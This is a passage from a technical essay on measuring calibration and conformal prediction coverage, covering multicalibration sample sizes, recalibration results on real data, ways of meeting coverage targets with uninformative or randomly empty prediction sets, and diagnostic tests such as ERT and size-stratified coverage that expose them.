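where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a right-or-wrong outcome. With 20 separate groups and 10 bins there are 200 cells, which need about 39,000 answers in total. Bins near 0% or 100% need fewer, because their outcomes vary less. If a model claims 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, about 85 answers are enough. But halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples the number.

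Even 39,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the answers fill the cells evenly, whereas many models give most of their answers with high confidence. If only one question in a thousand falls in a cell, the evaluator needs about 196,000 questions to get 196 answers there. Even a perfectly calibrated model would also fail about ten of the 200 checks by chance if each has a 5% risk of a false alarm. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 200 to 5% raises the requirement to about 510 answers per cell, or just over 100,000 in total.

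Well-calibrated models look miscalibrated when many cells have too few answers. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly over the 200 cells, each cell has five, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.15 within each group. The ECE of the worst of the 20 groups would be higher.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, demonstrate the problem using simulated peer reviews and company defaults, each described in a short memo. Because they wrote the simulations, they could calculate the exact probability that the paper in a memo would be accepted or that the company would default. They scored these exact probabilities as if they were a model's forecasts, using ten bins for both tests, with 53 groups for peer review and 45 for defaults. The true multicalibration error of these forecasts is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they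 tried, shrinking as the sample grew.

The same experiment included a forecaster who always gives the base rate, about 24% for acceptance and 21% for default. Its multicalibration error was substantially higher than that of an ordinary statistical model trained on 1,000 examples. The group check therefore detected the constant forecaster, even though the check overestimated the error of a perfect forecaster.

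An evaluator can reduce the noise by using a measure from Guy and colleagues, which doesn't use bins. They sort a group's answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers in the group. The group's score is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total, counting its start at zero. This equals the largest total error over any range of confidence. They then multiply each group's score by the noise expected in the whole test, divide it by the noise expected in the group, and report the worst group. Without this adjustment, the measure became noisy on two benchmark data sets.

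For the mixing model, the running total over medicine questions falls steadily from 0 to −0.1, so the expected score for medicine is 0.1. Medicine makes up half of the test, so the adjustment multiplies this score by √0.5, which gives about 0.071. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average adjusted score of at most 0.023 in any single group, well below the mixing model's score for medicine.

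### Evaluating a model and training one

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that training a model to a multicalibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples with known outcomes, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 examples compared with 400, before constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration takes fewer examples because a model can achieve it by giving every case the same probability. Some lists of groups rule this out and force the model to distinguish about 1/ε different probabilities, and estimating each one to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

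These lists of groups can be short. In the proof, the true probability rises in steps along a line of about 1/ε inputs, and the number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε). If a model has low multicalibration error on this list, its predictions must be close to the true probability on average, so low error on a well-chosen list can guarantee that a model is informative. But this list is built for an artificial problem with a known structure, and nobody has a comparable one for questions to a language model.

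If the list stays fixed as ε shrinks, the number of examples needed falls back to about 1/ε². This bound is less useful with many groups, because the argument relies on estimating a separate average for every combination of group memberships, and 20 overlapping groups can have about a million combinations. A model also needs more examples when it predicts several related quantities. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) that predicting an average, a variance and a skewness together takes about 1/ε⁵ examples. A hospital might want all three for the length of patients' stays.

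An evaluator has an easier statistical task than a developer because the model is already fixed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a regulator or user who checks a model that someone else trained. About (d + m)/ε² answers are enough for this check, where ε is the error, m is the number of different confidence values the model uses, and d measures how complicated the collection of groups is. For 20 groups, d is at most 4, so 5,600 answers are enough for ten confidence values and an error of 0.05, before constant and logarithmic factors.

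Adding more groups raises the number of answers needed only slowly. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that the uncertainty in the estimate depends only on the logarithm of the number of cells. By their formula, going from 200 cells to 20,000 multiplies the number of answers needed by about 1.8.

These theorems differ from the earlier calculation, in which the number of answers needed was proportional to the number of cells, because they weight each group's error by its share of the answers. They therefore guarantee little for small groups. With 20 separate groups of equal size, each has 5% of the answers. A model could get every answer in one group wrong with 100% confidence, and that group's weighted error would still be only 0.05. To notice a gap of 0.1 within the group, the evaluator needs to measure the weighted error to within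 0.005, which multiplies the number of answers in Okoroafor's bound by 100. The weighted guarantee is enough for someone who cares about the average user, but not for someone who has to assure each group that it can rely on the model's confidence.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate calibration error without a complete set of marked answers. Futami and Ishida use a representative sample of correct answers, a sample of unmarked answers and the base rate, so their method needs no answers marked as wrong. In the running example, 250 of the 600 correct answers are about medicine. With a base rate of 0.6, correct medicine answers make up 0.6 × 250/600 = 25% of all answers. Medicine is half of the test, so accuracy on medicine is 50%, and the constant model's confidence of 0.6 is too high.

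Calculating the error is easy for a short list of groups, since a computer can score them one by one. It can be very hard when a rule defines the groups, for example "every group that a small decision tree can describe". Okoroafor proves that, for some such collections, training a multicalibrated model is easier than calculating the multicalibration error of a given one. The calculation is difficult because the model's confidence on the worst group may be too high at some values and too low at others. Okoroafor's exact method runs a separate search for every pattern of too high and too low. Ten confidence values require 1,024 searches, which is feasible, but a hundred require about 10³⁰.

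### Results on real data

Hansen and colleagues ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular data sets, with more than 1,000 separately trained models. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each data set, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to gain little from group-by-group correction. The table gives results for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. Isotonic regression is a standard recalibration method that ignores groups, and the multicalibration rows show the better of two algorithms.

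| Model | Correction | Overall ECE | Worst group's ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 0.022 | 0.106 | 86.4% |
| Neural network | Isotonic regression | 0.020 | 0.108 | 86.4% |
| Neural network | Multicalibration | 0.019 | 0.088 | 86.4% |
| Naive Bayes | None | 0.277 | 0.544 | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes | Isotonic regression | 0.019 | 0.128 | 83.1% |
| Naive Bayes | Multicalibration | 0.019 | 0.122 | 83.5% |

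Naive Bayes, a simple and badly overconfident method, improved greatly, but isotonic regression achieved nearly all of the gain. The neural network's worst group had an ECE about five times its overall ECE, and none of the methods made much difference to this. MEPS has only about 10,000 cases, so part of the 0.106 must be noise from small groups. These results show that correction didn't help the neural network, but they don't show that it was calibrated in every group.

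Correction helped more on images and text, where there was more data. It reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. (These figures use a smoothed version of ECE.) For a model that detects toxic comments, correction reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Correction also requires data that the developer could have used for training. In one experiment with mortgage data, the split between training and correction that was best for the worst group reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

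Large companies have enough data to avoid much of this trade-off. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer specifies only which features matter, and the algorithm finds the groups. In live comparisons, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method that doesn't use groups, on 24 of 27 models.

Language models are worth checking for calibration gaps between groups because people ask them about such different things. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds gaps between languages. Models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA3, were well calibrated only in English, while Aya, designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language.

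Most questions don't come with group labels. Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering similar questions, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether the prompt requires high-school knowledge. They found that the basic correction algorithm overfits because it estimates gaps from cells with very few answers. Their improved version uses much wider bins, such as all answers with a confidence of at most 0.6, and replaces the constant shift with a smooth curve. It stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves, or when the next cell is too small.

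The table shows the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap), averaged over several small models, on five topics from MMLU, a set of exam questions. The last column shows results for a correction that fits two numbers to all the answers and ignores groups.

| Topic | No correction | Basic algorithm | Improved algorithm | Correction without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
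| Law | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Medicine | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Security | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Religion | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The correction without groups did better than the basic multicalibration algorithm on all five topics, and nearly as well as the improved version on most of them. Most of the gaps here came from general miscalibration rather than errors in opposite directions. Some remaining gaps were still large, such as the typical gap of 0.25 on religion after the best of these corrections, which would matter to anyone asking about that topic.

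Groups seem to help most when they add information about the model's errors that the existing groups don't provide. Fedorova and colleagues prove that an added group can lower the Brier score only if it does this. They had a language model answer questions about Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently, and used the answers as groups. On four sets of questions, adding these groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. Correcting by reasoning groups alone also made the estimates better calibrated within topics than ordinary recalibration did, even though the algorithm wasn't given the topics.

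## Mixed prediction sets and tests of conditional coverage

A developer can also reach a coverage target by mixing prediction sets that have no chance of containing the truth with sets wide enough to make up for them. Tests that compare coverage between kinds of question can miss this, because the developer can spread the useless sets evenly over every kind.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into sets with guaranteed coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues describe a simple version in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). The developer trains a model on half the data, predicts the other half, and records the size of each error. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest and puts a margin of that size on both sides of every new prediction. If the new case comes from the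 same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model has larger errors and gets a wider margin.

The method guarantees only marginal coverage, meaning that the 90% is an average over all the cases that could come up. Every case gets the same margin, which may be too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range, with 95% coverage, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The range could be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate.

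### Everything or nothing

The crudest way to meet a 90% coverage target is to give a set containing every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives this as an example of a rule that is valid but completely uninformative. If the question is when an artist painted a picture, the set contains either every year or none. The rule achieves exactly 90% coverage without a model or data.

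The mixing doesn't need to be random either. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline for checking coverage metrics. For a 90% target, it would give nine infinite sets and one empty set in every ten cases, so its coverage would be exactly 90% after each ten. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that gives the widest possible interval for the first 90% of cases and an interval of zero width for the rest.

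The 2023 paper also shows how a penalty on each case can expose such a rule. With a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance by which an interval falls short of the truth, or 0.1 times the distance by which it extends past it. Suppose the truth always lies at half the maximum distance from the prediction. A fixed margin of that size incurs no penalty, while the trivial rule incurs one on every case, so the difference between their total penalties keeps growing.

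Empty sets can also occur when nobody is gaming the metric. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) tested a conformal method on breast cancer diagnoses with a target of 80%. Almost 19% of its sets were empty, nearly all the others contained only the correct diagnosis, and none contained both diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the target required, and the empty sets brought coverage down to about 80%. Ordinary Bayesian sets had 99% coverage on the same data.

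### Shorter intervals on average

Evaluators usually check average length as well as coverage, which exposes a rule that gives infinite sets. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) formalise this comparison in *Bayes with No Shame* by favouring shorter expected length among methods that reach the promised coverage and giving no credit for extra coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that evaluators may be tempted to stop after plotting coverage and set size.

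*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can game these two measures together. In its example, 60% of patients recover within 4 years of a treatment and 80% within 5 years. Two doctors, Alice and Bob, give new patients a range for their recovery time. Alice always says 0 to 4 years. Bob says 0 to 5 years with probability 0.75 and otherwise says 0 to 0, meaning immediate recovery.

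| Doctor | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 4 years |
| Bob | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years |

Bob's ranges have the same coverage and a shorter average length, but a quarter of his patients get a useless one, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

Min and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, the "Prejudicial Trick", that works on top of any conformal method. Let t be the target coverage.

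1. Choose a probability p between t and 1.
2. For each new case, return an empty set with probability 1 − p. (If the answer is a number, return a single point.)
3. Otherwise, return the set that the conformal method gives at the higher coverage t/p.

With t = 0.9 and p = 0.96, 4% of the sets are empty and the rest have coverage of 0.9/0.96 = 0.9375. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9, as promised.

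To see when this shortens the sets, let L(u) be the method's average length at coverage u. The trick gives an average length of p × L(t/p), so it helps if

p × L(t/p) < L(t)

Writing u for t/p and dividing both sides by t turns this into

L(u)/u < L(t)/t

The trick therefore works if length per unit of coverage is lower at some coverage above the target than at the target. Alice's range has a length of 4/0.6 = 6.67 years per unit of coverage, and Bob's longer range has 5/0.8 = 6.25.

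The condition fails if the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A 90% interval is then 3.29 standard deviations long, and the trick with p = 0.96 raises the average length to 3.58. The trick works when the predictions are biased. If a model always predicts about 10 too low, an interval centred on its prediction must be about 20 long to cover many of the true values, and going from 90% to 94% coverage adds little length.

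For this reason, Min and colleagues added a bias to the data in their main experiment, which used ten datasets and a 90% target.

| Dataset | Ordinary length | Length with the trick | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS-19 | 42.34 | 41.92 | −1.0% |
| MEPS-20 | 41.98 | 41.41 | −1.4% |
| MEPS-21 | 42.28 | 41.90 | −0.9% |
| Bike | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| Blog-data | 41.67 | 41.13 | −1.3% |
| Bio | 21.13 | 20.44 | −3.3% |
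| Facebook-1 | 20.81 | 20.80 | 0.0% |
| Facebook-2 | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |
| Concrete | 10.32 | 9.87 | −4.4% |
| Star | 10.14 | 9.63 | −5.0% |

By their count, the trick gave shorter intervals on nine of the ten datasets. That count is generous, because it includes Facebook-1, where the difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.18. The gains on the three MEPS datasets and the blog data are only about one to two times their uncertainty. The gains are clear on Bike, Bio, Concrete and Star, although coverage on Concrete fell from 90% to 89%. With four times as much bias, the intervals were 3% to 4% shorter on all ten datasets.

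The saving can't be much larger than this. The non-empty sets are at least as long as the ordinary ones, so the expected saving is at most the share of empty sets, which must be below 10% for a 90% target. A saving of a few per cent could still decide a comparison between two similar methods.

Min and colleagues worry that complicated methods with random components may benefit from something similar to the trick without anyone noticing, though they don't accuse any existing method of using it. For example, some methods train a second model to estimate how wide each interval should be. A researcher who retrains this model several times and reports the run with the shortest intervals gets a shorter average length without learning anything about the task.

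### Why nobody can guarantee conditional coverage

Conditional coverage requires the target to hold for each kind of input separately. In its strictest form,

P(set contains the truth | input = x) ≥ t, for almost every x

so each patient's range must have a 95% chance of being right given everything the doctor knows about that patient. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, if the inputs are so varied that exactly the same one never comes up twice.

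*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. Pick any input, say a particular painting, and any possible answer, say 1642. Imagine a second world identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, the next case is this painting and its date is 1642. In the second world, this painting's date is always 1642, so a method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage in every possible world must include 1642 in its set for this painting at least 90% of the time.

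With n training cases, the chance that any of them reveals which world the data came from is at most nε, which is negligible if ε is small enough. The method must therefore include 1642 about 90% of the time in the real world too. The same argument works for 1643 and every other year, so every possible answer must be in the set at least 90% of the time. The everything-or-nothing rule meets this requirement exactly, and no method with the guarantee can do better. This is true even if the real data are simple and well behaved, because the guarantee must also hold for data that aren't.

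A weaker guarantee is to reach the target in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One way to meet it is to raise marginal coverage from 95% to 99.5%. Then only 0.5% of sets miss, and even if every miss fell in one group of that size, 95% of its sets would be right. But with normally distributed errors, 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. In some cases, the method that meets the guarantee with the shortest sets returns an empty set part of the time.

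A developer can guarantee coverage within each group on a fixed list, much as multicalibration does for confidence. The developer calculates a separate margin for each group from that group's errors. With a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine recorded errors needs a prediction set that contains every possible answer. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each case the widest margin that any of its groups requires. Their guarantee becomes useless if the collection of groups is too rich for the amount of data. This happens, for example, when the collection includes every group that a single straight cut through the data can separate and there are more than twice as many features as training cases.

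### Testing for violations

An evaluator can still look for violations in a model's actual prediction sets. The most common test in the literature sorts the test cases into groups, often by a clustering algorithm, and calculates

coverage gap = average over groups of |coverage in the group − target|

A stricter version reports only the group with the lowest coverage. These tests need many cases in each group and can miss a coverage problem that affects cases spread across the groups.

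The worst-case slab test searches for a group with low coverage instead of checking a list of groups chosen in advance. A slab is the set of cases for which some weighted sum of the features falls between two limits, such as everyone whose age plus half their weight is between 80 and 90. The test tries many slabs, ignores those with less than a chosen share of the cases, and reports the lowest coverage it finds. Because it tries so many slabs, one will usually have low coverage by chance, so the test tends to report a violation even when there is none.

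Size-stratified coverage groups cases by the size of their prediction sets. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) defines the size-stratified coverage violation as the largest gap between coverage and target in any size group. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports such a gap for a well-known conformal method on ImageNet pictures, where sets of 101 to 1,000 labels had about 97% coverage against a target of 90%. This excess offset lower coverage on easier pictures, which got smaller sets.

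Grouping by the true answer is a mistake, for the reason Dawid gave when he excluded groups picked by outcome. A correct 90% interval always leaves out the most extreme outcomes, so a group of only those outcomes has zero coverage.

### Training a classifier to predict misses

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, start from the observation that if every input has a coverage of exactly 90%, nobody can predict which sets will miss. The best forecast is then a 90% chance of a hit every time, where a hit means that the set contains the truth. If some classifier makes better forecasts than this, conditional coverage fails. Their measure is called the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT:

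ERT = average penalty for always forecasting t − average penalty for forecasting the true coverage at each input

The penalty must be a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, forecasting t for an input whose true coverage is c costs (t − c)² more than forecasting c, so

squared ERT = average of (t − coverage at x)²

In the running example, we can treat each answer as a prediction set with one member, so that coverage is the same as accuracy. Overall coverage meets the 60% target exactly, but coverage on the four kinds of question is 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The constant model always forecasts the target and has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while the informed model forecasts the true coverage of each kind and scores 0.19. The squared ERT is the difference between these scores, 0.05, which is also the average of the squared gaps between coverage and the target (0.3², 0.1², 0.1² and 0.3²).

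In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the true coverage at each input and has to use a trained classifier's forecasts instead. No forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, so the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the violation, apart from chance variation in the test. A classifier as good as the mixing model, which has a Brier score of 0.20, would give an estimate of 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, while one that used only the topic would give 0.24 − 0.23 = 0.01. A result near zero may therefore just mean that the classifier is weak, and a developer who wants to pass the test has a reason to choose a weak one.

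Braun and colleagues recommend a version that estimates the average absolute deviation from the target:

absolute ERT = average of s × (hit − t)

Here, hit is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if not. The sign s is +1 if the classifier forecasts coverage above the target and −1 if below. This version is easier to estimate because the classifier only needs to get right whether coverage is above or below the target.

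| Forecasts used in the running example | Absolute ERT | Squared ERT |
|---|---|---|
| Informed model (true values) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mixing model | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Topic-average model | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Constant model | 0 | 0 |

The mixing model's forecasts are inaccurate but always on the right side of 0.6, so they recover the full absolute deviation.

The test itself goes as follows.

1. Record for each test case whether the prediction set was a hit.
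2. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four of the parts to predict hits from the inputs.
4. Compare its forecasts on the fifth part with the constant forecast t.
5. Repeat until each part has been left out once, and average the results.

The classifier never forecasts a case it was trained on, so memorising chance misses doesn't help it.

Braun and colleagues compared the tests on simulated cases with eight features, only one of which affects how unpredictable the outcome is. They applied the tests to ordinary conformal intervals, which all have the same width, and to ideal intervals calculated from the true distribution. They used a coverage target of 90% and 1,500 test cases.

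| Test | Equal-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Lowest coverage in any slab | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified coverage violation | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Absolute ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Squared ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The absolute ERT detected most of the equal-width intervals' true average deviation, which was 0.098. Clustering barely distinguished the two kinds of interval, and the slab test indicated a large violation for intervals that had none. Grouping by size detected nothing because the faulty intervals were all the same size.

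The older tests need many cases. With 5,000, the coverage gap was still nearly the same for both kinds of interval, and with 50,000 the slab test still performed poorly on the ideal ones. The absolute ERT needs fewer cases. A hit or miss at 90% coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error on m cases is about 0.3/√m. For 1,500 cases this gives 0.008, in line with the variation between runs that Braun and colleagues report. By the same formula as for calibration gaps within groups, detecting an average deviation of 0.02 takes about 1,760 cases if the classifier always correctly predicts whether coverage is above or below the target. If it recovers only half of the deviation, detection takes four times as many cases.

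Real classifiers miss a good deal of the ERT. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues compared each classifier's result with the largest ERT that any classifier found at any test size. For the absolute version, the best classifier recovered 73% of that maximum on average, LightGBM (a fast method based on decision trees) 69%, and clusters only 34%. For the squared version, the figures were 54%, 46% and 11%. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default because it takes only a few seconds per thousand cases.

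They also used the ERT to compare conformal methods on 12 datasets. The methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest deviations, but better conditional coverage often meant larger sets. A developer judged on marginal coverage and set size therefore has little reason to improve conditional coverage.

### Random mixing passes these tests

A requirement of conditional coverage doesn't stop the Prejudicial Trick. Min and colleagues prove that if the original method has conditional coverage at every target level, the version with random empty sets has it too. The random choice has nothing to do with the input, so every input gets a real set with probability p, and that set covers the truth with probability t/p:

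coverage at x = p × (t/p) = t

The everything-or-nothing rule also has exactly 90% coverage at every input. Its true ERT is zero, as it is for the ideal intervals, because no classifier can predict a random draw.

The trick can even improve coverage in the worst group. Min and colleagues compared 15 ways of grouping the cases in five datasets, and the lowest coverage in any group rose for 12 of the 15 groupings. When they grouped the Bike data by month, for example, the lowest coverage rose from 82.6% to 85.7%. Wider intervals help most in groups where ordinary intervals miss often, and there the benefit can outweigh the loss from the empty sets.

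Min and colleagues therefore propose another measure:

interval stability = average over inputs of the variance in set size across repeated runs

Despite the name, a higher value means less stable sets. Alice scores zero because she always gives the same range. Bob's range has length 5 with probability 0.75 and length 0 otherwise, so he scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² ≈ 4.7. The evaluator has to ask for the same prediction more than once, and the developer must not fix the random numbers in advance.

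A high score doesn't prove that anyone used the trick. Min and colleagues also tested a legitimate method that estimates a separate width for each case and gives different results each time it is retrained. Its average score was slightly higher than the trick's on two of the ten datasets, although its scores varied a lot.

A score of zero is weak evidence too, since any deterministic method gets one. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and call zero a pass on this specific test only. Bob could make his method deterministic by giving the useless range to every patient whose file number ends in 00 to 24. Each patient would then get the same range every time they asked, and the average length and coverage would not change. Strictly speaking, conditional coverage would now fail, because each patient's range would have either a 0% or an 80% chance of being right. But a classifier could detect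 this only if it had the file numbers and learned the pattern. If Bob first scrambled the numbers with a cryptographic hash, no practical classifier would detect it.

### Grouping by set size exposes the empty sets

Grouping by set size works against both versions of the trick. The derivation that follows is original, but it needs only the definitions. An empty set can't contain the truth, so coverage among the empty sets is exactly zero, whether a random draw, a file number or a fixed cycle decided who got them. If a share e of all sets is empty and overall coverage is t, then

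coverage among empty sets = 0
coverage among all other sets = t / (1 − e)

If the coverage target is 90% and 4% of the sets are empty, the non-empty sets have 93.75% coverage. Under the everything-or-nothing rule, coverage is 0% for the empty sets and 100% for the full sets.

This check also needs very little data. An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so one is enough to show, without an answer key, that the target fails in that group. If 4% of sets are empty at random, the chance of finding none among 100 cases is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%. It would take about 500 cases to notice that the other sets cover the right answer 93.75% of the time instead of 90%.

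A method can have perfect conditional coverage and still miss its target coverage when its sets are grouped by size. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* states that coverage at every input implies coverage at every set size. That is true if the input determines the size, because each size group is then a collection of inputs that all have the right coverage. With random mixing, the same input can land in either group, and the size shows how the draw came out. The patient learns the size before anyone knows the outcome, so grouping by size doesn't break Dawid's rule.

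Requiring ranges of each length to reach the 60% target also removes Bob's advantage. A range from 0 to any number below 4 years covers fewer than 60% of patients, so Bob couldn't use any range shorter than Alice's, and his average couldn't be shorter either. This applies whether he chooses patients at random or by a file number unrelated to recovery. If he gave shorter ranges to patients who recover sooner, those ranges could reach 60% and would be an improvement.

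A similar requirement already exists for the threshold that determines how wide a prediction set is. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) requires correct coverage at each threshold separately, and notes that this excludes methods that reach the target coverage by "randomizing between full and empty prediction sets". *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) checks this by sorting the thresholds into buckets.

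The size groups have to be narrow, or padding will work here too. If a group combines 40 empty sets with 400 one-member sets, 396 of them correct, its coverage is 396/440, which is exactly 90%. The groups defined in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* start at sets with one member, so they leave out empty sets. Empty sets need a group of their own. For numerical answers, so do single points and very short intervals, because Min and colleagues found that the trick still worked when they replaced the empty sets with small ones.

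A mixture is harder to detect when the groups' coverage differs less. If a developer gives half of the cases 85% intervals and the other half 95% intervals, overall coverage is 90% and each group differs from that by only 5 points. The evaluator needs about 280 cases in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the mixture.

Failing this test doesn't prove bad intent, as the breast cancer example shows. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) considers a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities and wants the smallest sets with exactly 50% coverage. In its example, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6. A set with only that answer would have 60% coverage, so the forecaster returns an empty set one time in six to bring coverage down to 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. A developer with an innocent explanation of this kind can replace each empty set with the model's best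 single answer. Coverage then rises above the target, and sets that are certain to be wrong no longer lower the average length.

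## Sharpness requirements and proper scoring rules

The constant model and the everything-or-nothing rule both meet their targets without giving users useful information, so an obvious remedy is to require informative forecasts as well. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharp forecasts are concentrated, with narrow prediction intervals or confidences far from the base rate. Unlike calibration, which also depends on outcomes, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can measure it before seeing any outcomes.

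A simulation of 10,000 forecasts illustrates the principle. A single number describes each day's conditions, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with that number as its mean and a variance of 1. The ideal forecaster knows the number and reports the true distribution. The climatological forecaster reports the long-run distribution every day, much like the constant model. The unfocused forecaster blends the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, from his 2001 paper, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one forecasts too low, and one gives too wide a spread.

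| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters have coverage close to 90%. Hamill's students achieve this even though every one of their forecasts is biased, because their errors cancel. Average interval width separates the forecasters, as does the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be at most y?"

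### Where sharpness misleads

Rewarding sharpness without requiring calibration rewards bluffing. Suppose a fifth model in the running example, the zero-or-one model, reports a confidence of 1 on every easy question and 0 on every hard one. It is far sharper than the informed model, because the average squared distance of its confidence from the base rate is 0.26, compared with 0.05. But 20% of the answers it gives a confidence of 1 are wrong, and 40% of those it gives a confidence of 0 are right.

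Sharpness can be a misleading way to compare calibrated forecasters if their calibration holds only on average over all cases. Gneiting and colleagues prove this by construction. Suppose variable and steady days are equally common, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on variable days and 0.25 on steady days. The ideal forecaster gives the right interval for each kind of day, while the mixing forecaster makes the intervals too narrow on variable days and too wide on steady ones.

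| Days | Ideal width | Ideal coverage | Mixing width | Mixing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 3.29 | 90% | 2.61 | 81% |
| Steady | 0.82 | 90% | 1.31 | 99% |
| All | 2.06 | 90% | 1.96 | 90% |

The mixing forecaster has the right overall coverage at every level, including 90%, and its intervals are shorter on average. So an evaluator who applied the principle using only marginal coverage would pick the wrong forecaster.

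Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, criticised the four-forecaster simulation as partly unrealistic and questioned sharpness as a criterion. Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment on their paper also titled *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, replies that the sharpness principle is correct if calibration must hold within each group of cases that get the same forecast. The mixing forecaster fails this stricter test because its wider intervals have only 81% coverage. Among forecasters who pass, the expected value of any proper score depends only on sharpness, and the ideal forecaster is the sharpest.

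Tsyplakov concedes that the principle is hard to apply, since perfect calibration may be unattainable and it isn't clear how to compare forecasters who fall short of it by different amounts. A proper score avoids this problem because it combines calibration and sharpness.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take a bin of answers that all have confidence c, of which a share a is correct. The penalty is (1 − c)² for each correct answer and c² for each wrong one, so the average over the bin is

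a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

This is the same algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with the bin's accuracy in place of the true probability. Averaging over all answers gives

Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first term is a calibration error that squares each gap instead of taking its absolute value. The second, refinement, is the average variance of outcomes within a bin. Lower refinement is better, and it reaches zero when every bin contains only right answers or only wrong ones.

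Refinement can be split again. Let b be the base rate. The average of a over all answers is b, so

average of a(1 − a) = b − average of a² = b(1 − b) − average of (a − b)²

The term b(1 − b) is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the model's accuracy. The average of (a − b)² is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between bins. Putting the pieces together,

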